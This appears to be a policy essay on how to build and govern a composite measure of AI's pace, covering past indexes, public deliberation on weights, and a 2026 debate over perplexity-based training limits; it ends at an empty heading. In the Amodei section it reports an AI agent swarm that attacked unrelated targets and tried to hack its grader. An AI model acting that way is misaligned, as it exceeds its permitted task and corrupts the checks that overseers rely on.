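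Amartya Sen, who helped design the HDI, was at first against it because he thought any single number would be too coarse. He and Mahbub ul Haq had been discussing alternatives to GDP per person since they were students at Cambridge in the 1950s. According to Harvard Magazine's *Amartya Sen proposes a measure of poverty that looks beyond income*, Haq told him they needed "something as vulgar as GDP except concentrated on something meaningful like human life". Outlook India's *For Statisticians Only* describes Sen's contribution to the 1999 Human Development Report, in which he called the index "crude" and admitted that he had initially seen little merit in it.

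Drawing on a talk by Sen, Levine reports in *putting facts, values, and strategies together* that Haq expected a ranking of all countries to win media attention and reduce the influence of income figures. Sen agreed to help, and said the work took him only a few hours. He has since described the index as an "appetizer" for the many tables in the Human Development Report, which UNDP has published since 1990. The index did win publicity, and Sen (2000) wrote in *A Decade of Human Development* that Haq could hardly complain that the world had been slow to appreciate his work.

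UNDP chose the formula without a vote by governments. It used figures on health, schooling and income that other agencies already collected, so a government that disliked its score couldn't stop the index by refusing to take part. The UN General Assembly has recognised the report as an independent intellectual exercise. Little money depended directly on a country's score, so governments had less reason to fight scores they disliked.

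That independence let UNDP change the index substantially in 2010. It switched to a geometric mean, and replaced literacy and school enrolment with years of schooling, and GDP with national income. Ravallion attacked the resulting trade-offs, but no rival replaced the HDI. UNDP kept the same three dimensions, and it recalculated earlier years so that readers could still follow a country's progress.

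### The ICT Development Index: five years without agreement

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, had a much harder time with a more modest index. Its ICT Development Index compares countries' access to and use of the internet and telephones. It combined 11 indicators and came out regularly from 2009 to 2017, but then stopped for five years, as ITU's *History of the ICT Development Index (IDI)* describes.

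At a meeting in March 2017, experts agreed on a new list of 14 indicators, but they had not worked out how to deal with missing data or tested how the indicators behaved together. When ITU's staff tried to calculate the 2018 index, countries had supplied only 42% of the figures, so staff would have had to estimate the rest. Some of the new indicators also turned out to be flawed. ITU postponed the index, and a year later the data were not much better.

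Staff proposed going back to the old 11 indicators for 2019. Some countries objected, so ITU asked all 193 members. Of the 76 that replied, 49 were in favour, 17 were against and 10 had no preference. ITU decided that this was not a consensus. In 2020 it tried an index linked to the UN's development goals, and then a repaired version of the 14-indicator list. Many members supported the repaired version, but a few kept objecting, which was enough to block it. ITU's governing resolution required it to produce an index but provided no way to settle a disagreement about the method.

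In October 2022, at a conference in Bucharest, members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) agreed on a procedure for approving the method it uses to score countries. Under *Resolution 131 (Rev. Bucharest, 2022)* (2022), a method passes if at least 70% of the members that reply approve it, and it is then valid for four years. ITU publishes scores but no ranking, and any country can decline to take part. ITU must also publish its formulas and source data, and it may not alter an edition after publication.

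The voting rule alone would not have saved the index in 2019, because 49 out of 76 is only 64%. ITU also changed how it prepared the proposal. In 2023 it released a draft, received almost 100 comments on an online forum, answered them in writing, and then consulted governments, 14 of which sent 71 further comments. It dealt with the remaining issues in two more rounds of meetings. ITU's director for development then announced that 90 of the 92 members that replied had approved the method (Zavazava, 2023, *Résultats de la consultation relative à l'approbation de la méthode d'élaboration*). The index returned that December.

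The rebuilt index has ten indicators but omits some important things. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2026) explains that the index has no measure of digital skills because only eight countries have supplied data on overall skill levels since 2020. Members agreed on the index partly because it left out whatever they could not yet measure well. A composite measure of how fast AI is changing society might win approval in the same way, by leaving out changes in work.

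ITU members are now arguing about the method again, this time with a set timetable. ITU's list of proposals for 2026 includes one from China to measure 5G mobile network coverage instead of 3G. ITU's *Process for revising the ICT Development Index methodology* (2026) sets a final vote for January 2027.

### Global warming potential: how a time horizon becomes a weight

Governments that want to limit several greenhouse gases together need an exchange rate between them. The usual one is global warming potential (GWP):

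GWP = (heat trapped by one tonne of the gas over H years)/(heat trapped by one tonne of carbon dioxide over H years)

H is the time horizon, which the person using the formula has to choose. In 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, published values for horizons of 20, 100 and 500 years. It offered these horizons as candidates for discussion and gave none of them special significance.

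The choice of time horizon matters most for short-lived gases. Methane stays in the air for about 12 years, so a tonne of it does about 80% of its warming in the first 20 years. Much of a tonne of carbon dioxide stays for centuries. In the IPCC's 2013 figures, methane has a weight of 84 over 20 years. Over 100 years, methane traps only a quarter more heat than it does over 20, while carbon dioxide traps 3.7 times as much. Methane's weight therefore falls to 84 × 1.25/3.7, or about 28.

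Suppose a country with many cattle emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 million tonnes of methane a year.

| | 20-year horizon | 100-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a tonne of methane | 84 | 28 |
| Methane, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | 168 million | 56 million |
| Methane's share of the country's emissions | 63% | 36% |

If a government can afford to cut either one tonne of methane or 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide, it should cut the methane under a 20-year horizon and the carbon dioxide under a 100-year horizon. Measurements of the atmosphere can't show which horizon is right, because the choice depends on how much people care about warming in the next two decades compared with later.

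Critics also object that GWP doesn't measure temperature. If methane emissions stay constant, the warming they cause stays roughly steady, because old methane breaks down as new methane arrives. Constant carbon dioxide emissions keep adding to warming. A rival metric, global temperature change potential, compares the gases' effects on temperature in a chosen future year. For a year a century away, the IPCC's 2013 report gives methane a weight of only 4.

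Governments adopted the 100-year GWP anyway, in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The protocol gave each rich country one target for six kinds of gas, so that the country could start with whichever was cheapest to cut. A single target required an exchange rate between the gases. Without one, negotiators would have had to settle a separate target for each gas. GWP was already available, and officials could look it up in a table without running a climate model. The 100-year horizon probably helped because it was the middle of three.

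Countries still use the 100-year global warming potential to report their emissions under the Paris Agreement, and may add other metrics as extra information. Methane's official weight has risen from 21 to 25 and then to 28, as the science changed and governments accepted newer IPCC values, but the time horizon has stayed the same. Scientists can therefore revise the values as evidence improves, while governments keep control of the horizon, which evidence can't settle. This is a good model for a composite measure of AI's pace. Its makers could let statisticians update the benchmarks and surveys without reopening the weights each time.

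### Doing Business: a ranking worth manipulating

The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports ranked countries by how easy their regulations were on small and medium-sized firms. Bank economists built the first version for a report in 2002. An outside panel's review, *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), found that the Bank had since cited the reports in connection with 681 projects and $15.5 billion of lending. The rankings appeared on front pages and in election campaigns, so they were widely accepted, at least in the sense that governments cared about them.

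They cared partly because the ranking implied that less regulation was usually better. A low tax rate improved a country's score, although taxes pay for the roads and courts that firms need. After complaints, the Bank set a threshold below which lower taxes no longer improved a score, and in 2010 it removed labour regulation from the ranking. A 2013 review advised it to drop the overall ranking too, but the Bank kept it. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, recalls that he also had deep concerns about how easily the rankings could be manipulated.

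In October 2017 the draft of the next edition ranked China 85th, down from 78th. The Bank was then asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. According to *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), by lawyers the Bank later hired, managers had staff add Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have put China 70th. They also considered counting only whichever of Beijing and Shanghai scored higher. They abandoned both ideas. Staff then looked for individual figures that were open to reasonable question, and changed three of them. China's score rose by nearly a point, and the published report ranked it 78th again.

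The investigators concluded that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had played a key role. In a statement that Niepelt quotes in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, she disagreed "fundamentally" with their findings about her. The board of the IMF, which she led by then, decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly.

The investigators found similar problems in the 2020 edition. Staff changed Saudi Arabia's data so that the country would move past Jordan in a list of the most improved countries. They also left out three reforms by Azerbaijan because a manager doubted the reforms were real. On 16 September 2021 the World Bank (2021) ended the series. Alfaro and colleagues had just advised it to keep collecting the data but to stop using "arbitrary weights" to combine them and to stop ranking the results. The Bank's replacement,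 Business Ready, first appeared in 2024 with separate scores and no overall ranking.

### What agreement depended on

ITU had a mandate even in the years when it could not publish its index, so a mandate is not much use without a rule for settling disputes. UNDP published its index without a vote by governments, but it needed only figures they already supplied to other agencies. A research institute could start a composite measure of AI's pace in the same way, using public benchmarks and surveys. But to include the internal company records that Cotra and Narayanan wanted, it would need either the companies' consent or a government mandate.

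The World Bank published the method behind *Doing Business*, but it had few written rules about who could change the method or the data, and when. Staff told the investigators that nobody was supposed to announce a new method and apply it in the same edition. A manager did so a few weeks before the 2020 report came out, after learning that the change would lower Azerbaijan's score, and nobody could produce a written rule against it. The lack of such rules probably also discouraged staff from reporting what they saw. Each of the three changes to China's figures was a judgement call that somebody could have defended on its own. Only a rule fixed in advance would have made it clear that staff should not look for such changes after seeing the ranking. The makers of an AI composite will face the same temptation whenever a late survey or a doubtful benchmark would determine which year shows faster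 change.

Scheduled revision matters more for keeping a measure useful than for winning agreement on it. The 100-year horizon has no review date, and governments have used it for almost 30 years although the IPCC never gave it special significance. People who want a different horizon have to persuade governments to reopen a settled question, which is much harder than arguing for a change when a review is already due. The problem is more urgent for AI. Seventeen years passed between the last two versions of the national accounts, and Klyuev and Tebrake note in *New Standards for Economic Data Aim to Sharpen View of Global Economy* that smartphone apps and AI tools were not part of the digital world in 2008. Even ITU's four-year interval would be too long for a capability component, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A composite's benchmarks could be reviewed every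 year and its weights less often.

*Doing Business* is also the clearest case of a measure whose makers were too close to interested parties. The Bank sold governments advice on how to improve their scores, which the outside panel called "an apparent conflict of interest" (Bloomberg, 2021). The panel also found that governments had pressured the local experts who supplied the answers, NDTV reported. An organisation that measured AI's pace while selling consultancy to AI companies would have much the same conflict. Complete separation from those companies may be impossible, since they have some of the best data. GDP has this weakness too, because governments calculate their own, but an outside statistical office checks the figures of European countries.

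People accept measures they think are flawed because they share a need for them. Kyoto's negotiators needed an exchange rate between gases, and European governments need comparable accounts. When ITU asked its members whether to publish the 2019 edition of its index, 117 of them, a majority, did not answer, which suggests that most did not badly need it. A composite measure of AI's pace might meet the same indifference if it had no practical use. But when a measure has important uses, people also have a reason to cheat, as the World Bank found. ITU reduced that incentive by dropping its ranking, while UNDP kept one because Haq wanted the publicity. A measure that compares years instead of countries should be easier to agree on because it has no national ranking to dispute, though agreement would become harder if a government or company stood to lose from a report of rapid change.

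## What public debate can settle, and how to run it

People building a composite measure of how fast AI is changing society could choose its weights themselves or ask a few experts, as most makers of earlier indexes did. They could also ask the public. Statisticians have consulted the public about measures of well-being, and several groups have organised public deliberations about AI since 2025.

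### Where to draw the line

A question is for the public if two people who agreed on all the facts could still answer it differently, and for specialists if they could not. For example, two people may know exactly how many workers changed occupation last year and how far the ECI rose, and still disagree about which matters more. But whether a labour survey can detect a change of 0.1 percentage points is a factual question that a statistician can answer.

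Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, makes a similar distinction for AI governance in general. A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly selected people who study an issue and make recommendations. Xiyue considers assemblies well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. Xiyue thinks specialists should diagnose technical incidents, because the work is urgent, needs expertise and may involve information that is dangerous to share.

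Some choices need both specialists and the public. One is the choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean, which partly determines what counts as fast change. Suppose a measure has four components, which score 5, 1, 1 and 1 in one year and 1.8 each in another. The first year is faster by the arithmetic mean (2 to 1.8) and the second by the geometric mean (1.8 to 1.5). People who fear a sudden jump in capability will probably call the first year faster, while people who care about change across daily life may choose the second. Statisticians can't tell them who is right, but must warn them about each mean's weaknesses, such as the geometric mean falling to zero when any component is zero. So specialists should explain in ordinary language what each option implies, and the public should choose.

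This gives the specialists who write the options a good deal of power. If they offer only averages, nobody can choose a rule that raises an alarm whenever one component passes 4. The public therefore needs a chance to add options as well as choose among them.

### Britain's debate on well-being

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) held a public debate before it chose its measures of national well-being. According to ONS's *Measuring what matters* (2011), the debate ran from November 2010 to April 2011. The office asked people what mattered to them, which of those things a measure should reflect, and how to present the results. About 7,250 people, including schoolchildren, hospital patients and retired people, came to 175 events. The office also received more than 7,900 completed questionnaires, and about 34,000 contributions in all, including postcards and website comments. Anyone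 could take part, so the office warned that the answers did not necessarily represent the population.

Health, relationships, work and the environment were the top answers, a result that *Is there more to well-being than economics* (History of Emotions Blog, 2011) called "not exactly earth-shattering". But some answers surprised the statisticians. People wrote about religion much more than ONS had expected, and those who mentioned the environment mostly meant local green spaces. Statisticians working alone might well have chosen a measure like carbon emissions.

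More than a third of those who answered the online survey wanted a small selection of measures, more than a quarter wanted a large set, and less than a fifth wanted a single number. The office published a dashboard, but probably not mainly because of the debate. In *New Statistics for Old*, Paul Allin, a former director of the programme, writes that its design called for several measures and that the press was wrong to call it "Mr. Cameron's Happiness Index", after the prime minister who launched it. The office also added four questions about people's own well-being to its largest household survey in April 2011, just as the debate was ending, after consulting experts about them.

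The debate had more influence on which subjects the dashboard covered. ONS used the responses to draft a list of areas and headline measures, then held a second consultation, which drew 1,800 responses and found broad support. Choosing the measure for each area was more technical. ONS planned to check each candidate for accuracy, reliability and a reasonably long run of past data, and only later for whether the public accepted and understood it.

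The debate also helped the government answer critics. A government blog post, *Wellbeing measuring what matters* (2014), claimed that the framework was not "dreamed up by policy makers and statisticians in Whitehall". History of Emotions Blog reasonably objected to claims like this because somebody at the office had to decide which opinions were worth noting, and outsiders could not check those decisions against the original responses. The organisers of a debate on AI could avoid this problem by publishing the responses with names removed.

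### What 130,000 volunteers chose

The British debate produced a list of subjects but no weights. The OECD has collected weights from the public since 2011 through its Better Life Index, a website where people rate the importance of 11 aspects of life and see how countries compare under those ratings. OECD's *Well-being Data Monitor* describes the current version, in which each rating runs from 0 to 10 and starts at 5. The site divides each rating by the sum of all the ratings to get a weight.

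If an AI composite used this system, someone who raised capability to 10 and left the other three components at 5 would give capability a weight of 10/25, or 40%, and the others 20% each. That would be enough to rank Year A, when capability improved quickly, as faster than Year B, when adoption and work sped up. But the user may only have meant that capability is very important, since she can rate it without saying what she would give up for it. Rating every component 10 produces the same weights as rating every component 1.

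*What matters the most to people* (Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto, 2018) analysed the ratings of about 130,000 users. They gave the most weight to health, followed by life satisfaction, education and work-life balance, and the least to civic engagement. Differences between groups were fairly small. Income's share of the total weight was about 0.6 percentage points higher among men than among women, where an equal split across topics would give each 9.1%. Gender, age, region and living conditions in the user's country together accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation in weights, so most of the disagreement was between people who were similar in these respects.

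But these users had selected themselves. Fewer than 2% of the site's more than eight million visits led to a shared set of weights. Only 41% of these users were women and 3% were 65 or older, while 57% were between 15 and 34. Some may have answered more than once. Balestra and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that most were highly educated. This might explain why education ranked so high, an explanation that Scientific American's *How where you live affects the life you prefer or not* suggested for the index's early results.

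Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to under-represented groups. The OECD team decided against this because, in a country where women are better educated than men, giving women's answers more weight would make the sample even less typical in education. A few hundred people chosen at random can be a better guide to public opinion than 130,000 volunteers.

### Deliberation about AI

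The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the centre, part of a Swiss technical university, recruited an assembly of 40 people. It wrote to a random sample of 7,000 addresses in French-speaking Switzerland and received 734 completed questionnaires. Of the people who replied, 177 volunteered for four days of meetings in November 2025, and a weighted lottery chose 40 of them. The lottery reduced self-selection but did not eliminate it, because only about one person in ten had replied. Graduates made up 44% of those who replied, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the assembly.

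The members questioned experts and politicians, narrowed eight groups of issues to five, and agreed on 20 proposals. These included a federal AI office and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The members said in their opening statement that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics".

Respondents to the questionnaire were not asked to weight a measure, but their answers suggest that a debate about weights alone would be too narrow. 81% were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses of AI, 77% about deepfakes and disinformation, 65% about privacy, and 59% about job losses. None of the top three is among the four components used here. The makers of a composite might decide that those three concern AI's harms rather than its pace, but they should hear the argument before they fix the list of components.

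Deliberative polls involve more people and measure their opinions before and after they discuss an issue. In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one online about AI agents, with 503 people from the United States and India, in collaboration with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial matters, but were open to it with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it.

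The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had run a poll on AI regulation a month earlier, with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that the lab compared these participants with control groups of 273 and 67 people. Without a control group, researchers can't tell whether participants changed their minds because of the discussion or because of something in the news that week.

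### Ways to ask for weights

The most direct method is to give people 100 points to divide among the components, so that giving more to one means giving less to another. Balestra and colleagues describe an Italian survey in which newspaper readers divided 100 points among 11 aspects of well-being, as if allocating public money. Health received the most, followed by education and training. The readers' political views and education best explained their choices.

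The Swiss questionnaire suggests how much a forced choice can matter. When people rated each concern separately, privacy (65%) was only slightly ahead of job losses (59%). When they could name at most two priorities for AI policy, data protection received 36% of the choices, and preventing unemployment and supporting workers received 9%. The two questions asked about different things, since someone can worry about job losses but doubt that the government can prevent them. Still, weights based on the separate ratings would have been almost equal for privacy and job losses.

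Dividing points is quick, but people may not know what ten points for capability would mean in practice. Researchers can avoid this by asking people to choose between pairs of scenarios, then working out the weights from their choices. For example, they might describe Year A and Year B and ask which brought faster change. If a person treats the other three components as equally important, choosing Year A implies a weight of more than 27% on capability. The researchers then lower Year A's capability from 2.0 to 1.8 and ask again. Choosing Year A now implies a weight of more than 33%, so switching to Year B implies a weight between 27% and 33%.

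The question has to be which year brought more change, not which year people would rather live in. In a study described by Balestra and colleagues, Benjamin and colleagues gave 2,699 people 13 pairs of scenarios and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier. The two answers usually matched. Comparing scenarios also takes longer than assigning points, and someone has to explain what new things a model can do after a rise of 8 ECI points.

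The Delphi method is better suited to the specialists' questions. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed it in the 1950s to collect expert forecasts without letting the most senior person dominate. Experts answer separately and anonymously. An organiser then sends everybody a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts can revise their own answers. The process runs for two or three rounds. Suppose nine experts think AI affects employment after about two years, and a tenth says six years because she has studied hospitals. The other nine would read her reasons in the summary, even if she might have kept quiet in a meeting.

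Agreement in the last round can be misleading, because some experts move towards the middle to avoid defending an unusual view. The organiser should therefore publish the spread of first-round answers too.

### Turning many answers into one

The method used to combine people's weights can change the result. Suppose 60% of people want all four components weighted equally, and 40% want capability weighted at 40% and the other three at 20% each.

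| Weights | Capability | Each other component | Year A | Year B | Faster year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What 60% of people want | 25% | 25% | 1.375 | 1.40 | B |
| What 40% of people want | 40% | 20% | 1.50 | 1.36 | A |
| Average of everyone's weights | 31% | 23% | 1.425 | 1.384 | A |
| Median of everyone's weights | 25% | 25% | 1.375 | 1.40 | B |

The average gives the minority's result because it takes into account the size of each group's lead. The minority's weights put Year A ahead by 0.14, while the majority's put Year B ahead by only 0.025, so a minority of just over 15% would be enough for the average to rank Year A as faster. The median ignores how far people are from the middle, and here it gives the same answer as a majority vote on which year was faster.

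Median weights have their own drawback, since they may not add up to 100%. Suppose three people each give 70% to a different component (capability, adoption or work) and 10% to each of the others. The median for every component is then 10%. Scaling the medians up to total 100% gives every component equal weight, which none of the three wanted.

People may also answer strategically. Suppose 90 people out of 100 want equal weights and ten want capability at 40%. If everyone answers honestly, the average weight on capability is 26.5%, and Year B is narrowly faster. If the ten claim to want 100% on capability, the average rises to 32.5% and Year A is faster. The median is 25% either way, because people already above it can't raise it by naming a higher number. Scaling the medians to add up to 100% lets strategic answers shift the weights a little, but much less than averaging does.

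A random sample also helps, because a company can ask its staff to respond on an open website but can't get them all picked in a lottery. Fixing the weights before the year's figures exist helps too, since people then can't be sure which weights would produce the result they want. This protection is incomplete, because a company about to release a much better model knows which component will jump.

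On balance, the median is the better choice for weights, mainly because it is harder to manipulate. The makers should also publish the result under average weights. If the two methods give different answers about which year was faster, as they do here, the public's weights don't settle the question.

### Companies, governments and the public

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, objects to letting AI companies decide the pace of AI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called for a slower pace and for outside evaluators inside AI companies. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. In his view, the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

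Karpf's most concrete argument is that evaluators at an AI company would lack the independence of bank supervisors, who can work inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. The evaluators would either earn salaries like the company's staff, paid by funders with a stake in the company, or earn far less and eventually apply for a job there. The same problem applies to anyone who sets the weights for a measure of AI's pace while hoping to work at a company that the measure might slow down.

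The companies know the most about their systems and hold data that nobody else has. That is a reason to get the data from them and let outsiders check it, but not a reason to let them choose the weights. A better argument for letting them choose is that governments aren't neutral either. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that Washington and Beijing each fear that slowing down would give the other an advantage. They agree with Karpf that evaluators the companies engage can't reassure a rival, and they propose a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments.

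The Swiss respondents would probably approve of limiting the companies' involvement. The EPFL AI Center found that 57% had high or very high trust in universities to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 10% for technology companies. EPFL is itself a university, which may have influenced the answers.

Lack of knowledge needn't exclude the public either. In the same survey, 53% said they were not very familiar with AI or not familiar at all, but people can learn what they need for a particular decision, and they don't have to design the measure themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* outlines a council of 100 people who would study AI for three months and then select constitutions (documents that set out how an AI model should behave) from a pool drafted by others. Similarly, a panel could choose among prepared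 sets of weights after hearing specialists explain what each implies.

This answers most of the objection, but it gives a lot of influence to the people who explain the subject. The proposed council would learn from materials compiled by experts in government and industry, which would let the companies influence it again. In Switzerland, a professor from the centre that organised the assembly gave the main introduction to AI, and members ended the four days with a more favourable view of it. They rated the centre's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. But people new to a subject can't easily notice what a briefing has left out, so critics of the AI companies should help write it.

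### A workable sequence

1. Specialists publish a draft list of components, with the evidence on how well each can be measured.
2. The makers hold an open consultation to find out what the list is missing. They publish the responses, and don't treat the number of people who support an idea as a vote.
3. Specialists test the measures and use Delphi rounds for disputed technical questions. If they drop something that people wanted because nobody can measure it well, they say so publicly.
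4. An independent organiser recruits several hundred people at random and sets up a control group. Supporters and critics of the AI companies both check the briefing.
5. Participants divide 100 points among the components and then choose between pairs of invented years. The organiser shows them the trade-offs that their weights imply, and they can revise their answers.
6. The organiser combines the weights by a rule announced in advance, such as the median scaled to 100%, and also publishes the averages and the full spread.
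7. The makers fix the weights before the first year's figures arrive. When they publish a result, they report how often it would change under individual participants' weights.
8. A new random sample reviews the weights every four years, and checks whether the makers kept to their own rules.

Britain took 14 months to get from the start of its debate to the end of its second consultation. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favours a global citizens' assembly but doubts there are a few years to spare for one. The makers of a composite could start with one country and publish with equal weights in the meantime, provided they label those weights provisional and set a date for replacing them.

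## What happens when limits depend on the measure

A government could use a composite measure to decide when AI companies must slow down. The companies would then benefit from a low reading, whether or not it was accurate. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

A hospital with a target of treating emergency patients within four hours of arrival can meet it by hiring more doctors, or by leaving patients in the ambulance until a bed is free so that the clock starts later. Before the target existed, a short recorded wait was good evidence of quick treatment, because nobody had a reason to shorten the recorded wait without treating patients sooner. Once the target exists, managers look for the easiest way to shorten the recorded wait. How much less reliable the measure becomes depends on how much easier it is to change the recorded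 wait than to treat patients sooner.

AI companies can face this pressure in either direction. A developer looking for customers wants high test scores and may train its models for particular tests, while a developer close to a legal limit wants low scores. A measure that overstates capability while companies use it for advertising could start to understate capability once governments base legal limits on it.

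In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began arguing publicly over which measure could support such a limit. Their dispute concerns capability, which is only one of the four components used here. A limit on capability would not directly stop people from adopting existing systems, or firms from reorganising around them.

### Amodei's two essays

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried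 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to show the faults that matter now. In his view, studying today's models reveals much more, so even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Companies would still train new models, but more slowly.

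By November Amodei was also proposing legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, Anthropic also postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Anyone with access to the company can check a six-week delay against a calendar, but a speed limit needs an agreed measure of speed. OpenAI had proposed such a measure eight days earlier.

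### Loss and perplexity

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as math problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that, given the words so far, a model assigns a probability of 0.05 to "really", 0.5 to "like" and 0.1 to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is 2.0. This average is the loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is its exponential:

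loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens each time. A loss of 1.9 gives 6.7. Prediction is also a form of compression, because text that a computer can predict takes less space to store. At a loss of 2.0, each token takes about 2.9 bits.

A lower perplexity doesn't always mean more correct predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model has a lower perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. Suppose two models each choose between two tokens. One gives its top choice a probability of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, for a loss of 0.67. The other gives its top choice a probability of 0.99 and is right 80% of the time, but its confident mistakes raise its loss to 0.93. Under a limit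 on loss, the more accurate model would look weaker.

### Pachocki's common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. According to 机器之心's summary, perplexity captures a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as easily as benchmarks do. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody tests for yet, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

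*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal's central passage, in which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross one until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the current monitoring method, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be.

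OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

An unreleased OpenAI model from November stood at 0.732. OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later at the newer pace, or nearly a year and a half later at the old one. A limit at 0.70 could therefore take effect very soon, although the newer pace is based on less than a year of data.

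If the baseline were the pace of the years before 2026, the capability component of a composite would now be about 7. With the other three components at 1, the arithmetic mean would be about 2.5. But METR also found, according to 机器之心, that the ECI had not accelerated as much, so 2026 would look far more exceptional measured by loss than by the ECI.

### Ord, Mowshowitz and the problem of tokens

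Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objected that OpenAI had measured perplexity on code. Recent models train more on code, so the curve could have bent because developers changed the mix of training data. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and found the three moved closely together. This is decent evidence against the objection, but it comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, not from OpenAI's.

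Ord also suspected that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges testing the models on a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the earlier part of the curve.

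Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that perplexity covers only pretraining, so it is "missing at least half the picture". On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 is little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He adds that scores from different companies are not comparable, because they depend on the text and on how each company splits it into tokens.

Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 260, but one model splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200. The first has a loss per token of 2.0 and a perplexity of 7.4, while the second has a loss per token of 1.3 and a perplexity of 3.7. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy. Dividing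 the total loss by the number of characters does remove the difference, but the companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

Mowshowitz nevertheless supported publishing the figures and asked Anthropic and Google to do the same. He thought the numbers didn't need to be comparable at first, because the trend within each company matters most.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objected to limiting any property of finished models. A company held at a limit can keep discovering better methods, and could use them all at once when the limit ends, or a thief could steal them all. He would rather cap computing power or require a delay before companies deploy new models. His objection applies equally to limits on the ECI and limits on loss.

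### Kaplan's reply

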